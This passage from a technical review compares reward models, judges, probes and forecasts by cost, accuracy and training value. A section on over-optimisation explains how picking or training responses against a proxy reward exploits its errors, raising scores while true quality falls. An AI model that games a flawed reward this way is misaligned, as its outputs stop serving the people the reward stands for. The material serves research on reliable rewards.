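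Prompted judges have had a different disadvantage because they usually receive no labels, while probes and tuned reward models receive hundreds or thousands. A fair test would let the judge use the same labels, as examples in its prompt or to revise its instructions, and would include both orders of the responses. *JudgeBreak* comes closest to this with its tuned GPT-5.4 prompt.

Forecasts are the hardest to compare with the other methods, because most published ones predict a reward model's score or whether an answer will be correct. No study has compared a forecast, a reward model, a judge and a probe on the same human votes. Such a study could use votes between the responses of two generators. The forecast would receive only the prompt and the generators' names, while the other predictors would also receive the finished responses. The difference in accuracy would show how much a developer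 loses by deciding before the responses are generated.

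## What each predictor costs

A preference predictor can require labels, training, and compute to run on new responses. A prompted judge needs no labels or training but takes the most compute to run. A small readout of hidden states that the generator has already computed takes almost no extra compute to run, so nearly all the resources it needs go into labels and training.

The last column of the table gives the number of arithmetic operations for one 1,000-token response, ignoring the prompt and assuming models with 8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report the training figures for ProbeRM, and Guo and colleagues those for SWIFT.

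| Predictor | Labels | What training changes | Operations per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 80,000 pairs for the older Skywork model, 26 million for Skywork-Reward-V2 | Usually all the weights | 16 trillion |
| Implicit reward | Preference pairs, as for a reward model | Usually all the weights | 32 trillion, because two models read the response |
| Language-model judge | None if prompted, about 73,000 pairs for RM-R1 | Nothing if prompted | 48 trillion if it writes 2,000 tokens |
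| Probe on a separate reader (ProbeRM) | 95,017 pairs, plus two models' ratings of 20,000 responses | Small added matrices and five linear probes | 16 trillion |
| Readout of the generator's own states (SWIFT) | 48,000 answers marked by a program | About 270,000 parameters | 0.5 billion |
| Forecast from the prompt (Hasanaliyev and colleagues) | 64,000 reward-model scores per generator | One linear regression | None for the response |

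### Counting operations

A language model uses each parameter about once per token, for one multiplication and one addition. A reward model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 2 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 16 trillion operations to read 1,000 tokens. This leaves out the work of relating tokens to each other, which matters more in long texts. A judge of the same size that also writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning processes 3,000 tokens, which takes 48 trillion operations. SWIFT applies 270,000 parameters to each token, so it needs 540 million operations for the same 1,000 tokens, about one thirty-thousandth of the reward model's total.

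Size matters as much as method. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model has 0.6 billion parameters and needs 1.2 trillion operations for the same response.

The judge is slower than the reward model by much more than a factor of three. A model can read all 1,000 tokens of the response in one pass, but it writes one token at a time, and the chip must read all the weights from memory again for each new token. Suppose a chip performs 100 trillion operations and reads 2 trillion bytes of memory per second. Reading the response takes 0.16 seconds. The weights take up 16 billion bytes at two bytes each, so writing each token takes at least 0.008 seconds, and writing 2,000 tokens takes at least 16 seconds. The judge is then about 100 times slower than the reward model.

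Running many judgments at once closes most of that gap, because one pass through the weights can add a token to each judgment. Writing 50 judgments in parallel still takes about 16 seconds, or 0.32 seconds each, which brings the judge's total time per judgment back to three times the reward model's. A judge that answers with a single letter avoids nearly all of the extra time.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model scores a response in a single pass, but that pass covers the whole response, so scoring a 1,000-token response takes the same arithmetic as writing 1,000 tokens. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* equates scoring with writing one token, which is right only for the number of passes.

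This also affects how much SWIFT saves in best-of-N sampling. An 8-billion-parameter generator uses 16 trillion operations to write a response, and scoring it with a reward model of the same size takes another 16 trillion. But on the example chip, writing one response takes 8 seconds and scoring it takes 0.16 seconds, so a user would hardly notice the added delay. SWIFT's savings matter most to a developer whose chips are fully occupied.

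### Measured running times

Wang and colleagues timed ProbeRM and competing methods on the same two V100 graphics processors, a 2017 design. The table shows how many seconds each method took on each complete test set, and the total also includes RewardBench 2.

| Predictor | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' choices | Total for four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProbeRM, 4B | 99 | 371 | 546 | 1,351 |
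| ProbeRM, 8B | 149 | 559 | 788 | 1,997 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 7B | 114 | 435 | 658 | 1,626 |
| Older Skywork reward model, 8B | 158 | 443 | 779 | 1,806 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 2,403 | 9,364 | 2,110 | 15,277 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted with a rubric | 3,061 | 33,792 | 1,528 | 41,233 |
| RM-R1 on Qwen2.5-7B | 8,020 | 62,340 | 1,466 | – |

Rubric judges of matching size took 17.5 times as long as the 4B version of ProbeRM and 20.7 times as long as the 8B version. The ratio varies a lot between test sets. RM-R1 took only 1.9 times as long as the 8B ProbeRM on the teachers' choices but 54 times as long on JudgeBench, probably because it writes out its own solution to a mathematics or coding problem before judging the answers. Predictors that score responses separately also have an advantage on RM-Bench, because they can reuse scores across its 11,943 comparisons, which involve only 7,962 different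 responses.

Ordinary reward models don't write out reasoning either, and the 8B ProbeRM was 11% to 23% slower than the four in the test. The extra time may come from collecting hidden states from six layers, or from differences between the base models. It can't come from the five probes themselves, which together need only about half a million operations per response. The 4B version was the fastest predictor in the study, but it is about half the size of the reward models. Probes therefore have no speed advantage over reward models when both have to read the response from scratch, but they can produce any number of scores, such as ProbeRM's five ratings, from one reading.

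SWIFT scores a response without processing its text again. Guo and colleagues' versions have 180,000 to 300,000 parameters, while the six reward models they compared it with have 6.7 to 13 billion. They measured the average time and number of operations per response, and both were lower for SWIFT by orders of magnitude. A version that used only four layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had about an eighth as many parameters as the version that used all the layers, and nearly the same average accuracy on three mathematics datasets (74.5% against 74.6%).

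Each version of SWIFT learned from 48,000 answers, while the reward models learned from 160,000 to 1.5 million responses. A reward model can score any generator's text on any subject, but Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT separately for each combination of three generators and six datasets. Eighteen training sets of that size contain 864,000 answers, which is within the reward models' range.

### Prices for human and machine labels

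Many older label prices come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks that closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to its *Pricing* page. One alternative is Prolific, which recruits paid participants for online studies. Prolific's *Get expert human feedback, fast* recommends paying at least $12 an hour, and more for specialised skills. Prolific usually adds a fee of 42.8% for companies or 33.3% for universities and non-profits, so a company pays about $17 an hour at the minimum rate. If comparing two responses takes two minutes, each comparison costs 57 cents, and three opinions on the same pair cost $1.71. Customers also pay a small amount to people who fail the customer's own screening test.

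Three studies give prices for actual work. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Prolific participants and GPT-5.2 labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) hired people to decide whether "they" in a sentence was singular or plural. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers assess AI-written legal work, and used hourly rates of $1,000 for lawyers at large firms and $125 for lawyers recruited through a data company. The comparison prices below follow from those rates and a median time of 1.92 minutes.

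| Task | Who did it | Price per label |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling a short comment | GPT-5.2 | $0.001 |
| Labelling a short comment | Prolific participants | $0.08 |
| Interpreting "they" | Crowd workers | $0.41, or $0.93 per usable label |
| Interpreting "they" | Local students | $0.69 |
| Comparing two pieces of legal work | Lawyers at $125 an hour | $4.00 |
| Comparing two pieces of legal work | Lawyers at $1,000 an hour | $32.00 |

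The crowd workers in the pronoun study looked cheaper than the students until the researchers discarded more than half of the workers' labels. Discarded labels also raise the real cost of commercial contracts, on a larger scale. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000 and expects buyers to throw out a larger share of the early batches.

Experts cost less when they compare than when they grade. The lawyers took a median of 4.73 minutes to score one piece of work against a rubric, which comes to $9.85 at the lower rate. They also put the better work first more often when comparing (66.9% of the time) than when scoring (54.2%). Yang and colleagues knew the intended order because they had prompted a model to write at three levels of quality. However, the better work was usually longer. The researchers reversed the lengths in a follow-up, and estimate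 from it that about two-thirds of the comparisons' lead over chance was associated with length. Some of the time saved may therefore come from lawyers picking the longer document.

A machine label can cost far more than a tenth of a cent. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues put up to eight example pairs into each labelling prompt. If every response had 1,000 tokens, eight pairs would add 16,000 tokens per label. In the final stage they also used models that search the web, including OpenAI's Deep Research, which carries out long investigations.

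### Access, refitting and storage

A developer who can't get a hosted model's hidden states can feed the finished text to an open model and probe that model's hidden states instead, but reading the text takes 16 trillion operations. Another option is the less accurate version of SWIFT that uses logits, which some hosted models have exposed.

A new version of the generator has different hidden states, so the developer has to train SWIFT again. Writing the 48,000 new answers for training takes as many operations as scoring 48,000 answers of the same length with a reward model of the generator's size. SWIFT therefore reduces the total number of operations only after the developer has scored more than 48,000 responses from that version. A program can mark mathematics answers at almost no cost, but the developer would have to pay people for new preferences.

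Reward models still work on text from a new generator, but they may work less well. Lambert advises collecting preference data on responses from the current family of models, because each family has its own writing patterns. Buyers of this data also have to book annotators in some fields weeks ahead, and if there is a delay, the data can be out of date by the time it arrives.

Saved hidden states can take up a lot of space. ProbeRM uses 49,152 numbers per response, or about 0.1 megabytes at two bytes each, so its 20,000 rated responses need only 2 gigabytes. SWIFT uses 135,168 numbers per token with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, so a 1,000-token response takes up 270 megabytes, and 48,000 of them would fill 13 terabytes. The four-layer version would need 1.6 terabytes. Once SWIFT is in use, it doesn't need to save hidden states, because it can compute the weighted average from two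 running totals.

ProbeRM also depends on ratings from GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model. Wang and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce those ratings once the company changes the model. A developer who refits the probes later may have to pay for a complete new set, because old and new ratings might not be comparable.

### When training a predictor pays for itself

*SP^2DPO* (2026), a paper on preference tuning, lists what determines the bill for a hosted judge and warns that judging can dominate an experiment's budget. For *M* items, *P* calls per item and a retry factor ρ, the cost is

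$$M\,P\,\rho\;\frac{T_{\text{in}}\,p_{\text{in}}+T_{\text{out}}\,p_{\text{out}}}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T_{\text{in}}$ and $T_{\text{out}}$ are the tokens read and written per call, and $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per million tokens.

Suppose a service charges $1 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At these prices, GPT-5.2's $0.001 per comment would cover reading 1,000 tokens. A judge that reads 2,500 tokens (instructions, prompt and two responses) and writes 2,000 costs 2.25 cents per call, or 4.5 cents to compare a pair in both orders. Writing accounts for almost 90% of that cost. If the judge answers with one letter, the cost falls to about 0.5 cents per pair.

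If a trained predictor costs *F* to build and $c_p$ per pair to run, and the judge costs $c_j$ per pair, training pays for itself after

$$\frac{F}{c_j-c_p}$$

pairs. Labels make up most of *F*. Training takes about three times as many operations per token as reading, so an 8-billion-parameter reward model needs about 2.7 hours on the example chip for 10,000 pairs of 1,000-token responses. The labels for those pairs cost $5,700 at 57 cents each. Computing becomes a serious expense only with much more data. One pass over 26 million such pairs would occupy the same chip for about 290 days.

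The running cost $c_p$ is small by comparison. Scoring two responses takes 0.32 seconds, which costs less than a tenth of a cent if the chip is kept busy and its price is below $11 an hour. The next table excludes both this cost and the cost of computing for training.

| Labels bought | Cost | Pairs needed to beat a reasoning judge (4.5 cents) | Pairs needed to beat a one-letter judge (0.5 cents) |
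|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 crowd comparisons | $570 | 13,000 | 114,000 |
| 1,000 comparisons by lawyers at $125 an hour | $4,000 | 89,000 | 800,000 |
| 10,000 crowd comparisons | $5,700 | 127,000 | 1.1 million |
| One small commercial contract | $500,000 | 11 million | 100 million |

A predictor is much easier to justify when it replaces human labelers. Each comparison it makes saves the price of one label, so training on 10,000 labels pays for itself after about 10,000 more comparisons. The same holds for a predictor trained on an expensive judge's verdicts.

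Best-of-N sampling reaches these volumes quickly. Finding the best of 16 responses by knockout takes 15 comparisons per prompt, so a developer passes 127,000 comparisons after about 8,500 prompts. Comparing two models on 1,000 prompts with the reasoning judge costs $45, which leaves no financial reason to train a predictor.

The calculation assumes that the predictor and the judge are equally accurate. It changes completely if a free reward model is good enough, because developers can download Skywork-Reward-V2 and avoid paying for training labels. They still need labels to test it on their own material, but 500 crowd comparisons cost about $285 and are enough to measure an accuracy near 75% to within four points.

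## What happens when outputs are chosen or trained by the predictor

A predictor can be right about most pairs and still choose badly from a large set of candidates. A response may get a high score because it is good or because the predictor overrates it. Picking the highest-scoring response therefore favours overrated responses as well as good ones.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, describe the simplest case, in which a score *s* is the true quality *X* plus independent noise *Z*. If both follow normal distributions with an average of zero, the expected quality of a response with score *s* is

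$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid s]=s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If a predictor's errors vary as much as the true quality of the outputs, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is error. Such a predictor picks the better of two outputs 75% of the time, which is close to the accuracy of the best open reward models at predicting users' votes.

In this case, more selection always raises true quality, but by less than it raises the scores. Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose that one response in 100 has a flaw that makes the predictor score it above every response without the flaw. Only 2% of random pairs contain exactly one flawed response, so this error lowers pairwise accuracy by at most two points. But with 64 candidates, there is a 47% chance that at least one has the flaw, in which case the predictor will choose a flawed response.

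### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Researchers measure the amount of selection by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the chosen responses and the generator's ordinary ones. For best-of-N it has a simple formula. Let *u* be the share of the generator's responses that score lower than a given response. For an ordinary response, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of *N*, its probability density is $Nu^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

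$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\!\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The result is the same for every generator and predictor, as long as no two responses tie. The table combines this result with the two examples. Scores and quality are in standard deviations of true quality above the generator's average.

| N | Distance from the generator | Score of the chosen response | Its true quality | Quality with a perfect predictor | Chance of choosing the rare flaw |
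|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 | 15% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 | 47% |

Going from 16 to 64 candidates quadruples the compute needed for generation. It raises true quality by 0.41 in the noise example and triples the chance of choosing a flawed response in the other example.

### True quality rises and then falls

Measuring true quality at every stage of optimisation would have taken too many human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, called proxies, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised responses for a proxy's score and checked the gold model's scores for those responses.

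The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. The decline is called over-optimisation. If *d* is the square root of the distance from the original model, these formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the optimisation method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that value. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

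Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Going through the same data four times didn't help, but four times as much new data helped substantially. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance.

Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-N for the same gain, so the safe distance differs between the two methods. In these experiments, the usual penalty for distance from the original model worked like stopping training earlier and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

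Over-optimisation also occurs when training doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods such as DPO and measured quality by win rates judged by GPT-4. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length during training didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

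### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their mathematical model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With *M* training comparisons and an allowed distance *K*, the average gain is at most

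$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where *p* is the share of all possible responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The first term limits the gain from selection even with perfect knowledge of quality, and the second limits what the comparisons can reveal. Beyond the point where the two are equal, more optimisation can't raise the limit but can still exploit errors.

For large *N*, the best-of-N distance is close to log *N* − 1, so the formula suggests that the number of candidates worth drawing grows at most in proportion to the number of training comparisons. It could grow as slowly as the square root of the number of comparisons, because the best method the researchers could construct falls somewhat short of the limit. Nobody knows *p* for real prompts, so a developer has to find the best *N* by testing.

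The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues tried up to 8,192 candidates per prompt and recorded the highest average gold reward. They repeated this with different numbers of training comparisons (*M*), from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 99.0% for log *M*, 80.3% for √*M* and 57.1% for *M*. The peak clearly grows very slowly with *M*, but these results barely distinguish √log *M* from log *M*. √log *M* had a clearer advantage with the larger proxies.

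If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √log *M*, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%. Growth was also slow when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. But both this study and the one by Gao and colleagues used a reward model to judge quality, so neither shows where people's preference for the chosen responses would peak.

### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts results

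Developers usually pick a reward model by its benchmark score, and for best-of-N this works fairly well. Malik and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model from the Tulu 3 series write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests, and used 113 reward models to choose among them. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the test results of the chosen responses. Most of the tests have checkable answers, such as those in mathematics, coding and factual questions, so the correlation mainly concerns finding correct responses. It may also be lower among the best reward models, because the 113 cover a wide range.

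In reinforcement learning, by contrast, reward models with RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 68 produced similar results. Malik and colleagues trained the same Tulu model with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tests. The average started at 54.1, and reward models in that range raised it to around 60.3, the score DPO achieves with the same preference data.

The match between the reward model and the generator mattered more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model started from a different base model than the generator, even a closely related one, or was trained on different prompts. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the generator. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model instead of downloading the finished one.

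Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, tested a different kind of benchmark, MRMBench, which trains probes on a reward model's hidden states to recognise six qualities: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model scores well if the probes recognise these qualities accurately. The researchers trained ten reward models and used each to train the same generator. For every quality, benchmark accuracy correlated with the generator's win rate at above 0.8.

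These correlations are less impressive than they look, because almost any measure that improves with more data would correlate with results in this group of reward models. The ten models were built from two base models with five amounts of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs. The study doesn't show that MRMBench could choose between reward models of different designs.

Huo and colleagues also used the hidden states to decide when to trust a reward. They grouped labelled responses into clusters for each quality, and skipped any training response whose hidden state was far from every cluster. The trained generator's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they skipped the same number of responses at random. Each win rate comes from a single training run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

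For personal preferences, a reward model's benchmark accuracy is only weakly linked to the quality of the outputs it helps produce. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to select from 16 responses and to train a small generator, and a language-model judge checked the results against each user's list of wanted points. The rank correlation between these results and accuracy on *Personalized RewardBench* was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for reinforcement learning, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older personalised benchmarks. With six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, yet Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark predicts practical results faithfully. They argue that the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the accuracies precise but doesn't make up for having only six models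 to compare.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses the gaps between them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why equally accurate reward models can therefore differ in how useful they are for training. Suppose one reward model gives three responses scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both rank the responses identically, so their pairwise accuracy is the same. But the variance of the second model's scores is 2,500 times smaller, which leaves the generator almost nothing to learn from.

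Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

where π is the generator at the start of training. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. Multiplying every score by a constant would also change the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. What matters then is how well a reward model separates the responses that this generator is likely to write.

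They also prove, in a simplified setting where each possible response has its own adjustable probability, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a generator arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks nearly every pair of responses wrongly. The inaccurate model in the proof must still reward some responses that really are better. A reward model can separate one generator's responses well and another's poorly, so the best reward model depends on the generator. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a proxy reward sometimes produced a better generator than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores varied more.

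Low variance in the scores given to responses to the same prompt could help explain the poor results Malik and colleagues observed with mismatched base models, although they didn't test whether it was the cause. A developer can check for low variance with little compute by drawing several responses to each training prompt and measuring how much their scores differ.

### Probes for factual claims as rewards

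Rewards can also come from a model's hidden states. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to make fewer false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, first labelled claims in the model's long answers as supported or false. One probe learned to find claims and a second to estimate whether each was false. When the second probe flagged a claim, the model processed it separately and kept, retracted or corrected it. Two more probes estimated whether the retraction or correction was good.

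During training, the reward was the relevant probe's estimate multiplied by two ratings from the original Gemma model, for readability and for staying on topic. The complete system reduced false claims by 58% when it chose the best of 32 retractions or corrections for each flagged claim. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
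| Seeing its own corrections makes the model more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections resolve false claims | 13 |

Without reinforcement learning, the original model with the same monitoring and corrections achieved a reduction of about 31%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from running the probes while the model writes.

Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search instead would have cost $344,064, or 90 times as much. They didn't train a model with the Gemini rewards, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the cheaper method reduced quality. When used to choose the best of 256 corrections, the probes had a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than Gemma's own written ratings.

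Training with probes that detect factual errors made the model's answers more accurate, without a measurable gain in overall preference. Gemini, used as a general judge, compared 1,000 pairs of answers from the original and trained models, without corrections inserted, and chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final measurements, so any systematic mistakes it makes about facts would affect both.

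### Probes as judges during training

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a probe to reward a wider range of qualities. Each science question in their training set has its own rubric with weighted criteria. A small model with fixed parameters reads the question, the response and one criterion, and a linear probe on its final hidden state estimates the probability that the response meets the criterion. The weighted estimates form the reward. They trained the probe on 500 responses labelled by GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43.

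The researchers trained the same 4-billion-parameter generator with five judges, all built on Qwen3 models. GPT-4o then scored the results against the rubrics. The untrained generator scored 0.232.

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed responses (F1) | Score of the trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6B | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7B | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4B | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8B | 0.864 | 0.506 |
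| Written verdicts, 8B | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The written verdicts took 10.7 times as much judging time as the 1.7B probe, but the whole training run took only 1.26 times as long, because the judgments ran in parallel and the generator's work took most of the time.

Generators trained with the two most accurate probes were worse than the one trained with the 1.7B probe. Xie and colleagues found that the larger probes gave many responses rewards close to the maximum or minimum, which left less variation for the generator to learn from. This fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, but Xie and colleagues offer it only as a possible explanation. Spreading out the larger probes' rewards and repeating the training would test this explanation directly.

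GPT-4o supplied both the training labels and the final scores here too, but members of the research team also compared 100 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. In 72 pairs, they preferred the answer from the generator trained with the 1.7B probe to the one from the untrained generator. They didn't compare the probe-trained generator with the one trained on written verdicts, so its lead over that generator, 0.643 to 0.594, is based on GPT-4o's scores alone.

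### When the hidden states change during training

Training a generator can change the score that a probe on its hidden states gives a text, even though the text and people's opinion of it are the same. If training changes the hidden state for the text from *h* to $h'$, the score from a probe with weights *w* changes by $\langle w,h'-h\rangle$.

Xie and colleagues avoided the problem by using a separate model to read the texts. Its hidden states for a given text never change, although the generator's texts do as it learns. On responses from two unfamiliar generators, the 1.7B probe's agreement with GPT-4o fell from 0.835 to 0.741.

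Training a model against a probe of its own hidden states can make the probe less reliable. Prasad and colleagues instead ran their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma model. When they switched the probes to the trained model's hidden states after training, the success rates for corrections and retractions stayed essentially the same. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to run only one model after training. But the check covered a single run of 360 steps, in which the rewards had always come from the frozen copy. It doesn't show that a probe would stay accurate if it read the changing model's hidden states throughout training.

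Another approach is to keep updating the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* presents R2M, which adds a small attention module to an ordinary reward model so that it can also take the generator's latest hidden states as input. After each training step, R2M treats the responses it scored highest and lowest for each prompt as a preference pair and updates only the attention module and the score layer, using no new human labels. A second term in the loss spreads the scores apart when they are nearly equal.

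The researchers compared R2M with RLOO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that keeps the reward model fixed. The first two columns show length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the third shows win rates for summaries of Reddit posts.

| Training method | Chat, Qwen2.5-3B | Chat, Llama-3-8B | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
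| Fixed reward model | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Hidden states added, but no updates | 15.8% | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| Score layer updated, without hidden states | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Adding hidden states without updates made results much worse than leaving them out. That version's attention module had never learned to use the hidden states, so the drop doesn't measure how quickly a trained probe becomes outdated. In the full method, replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama result from 34.5% to 25.4%, which is better evidence that they contain useful information.

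On an UltraFeedback test set, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 77.4% after training alongside the Qwen generator and to 78.6% alongside the Llama generator. However, UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, and the chat training used prompts from the same dataset, so the improvement might be smaller on people's choices or unfamiliar prompts.
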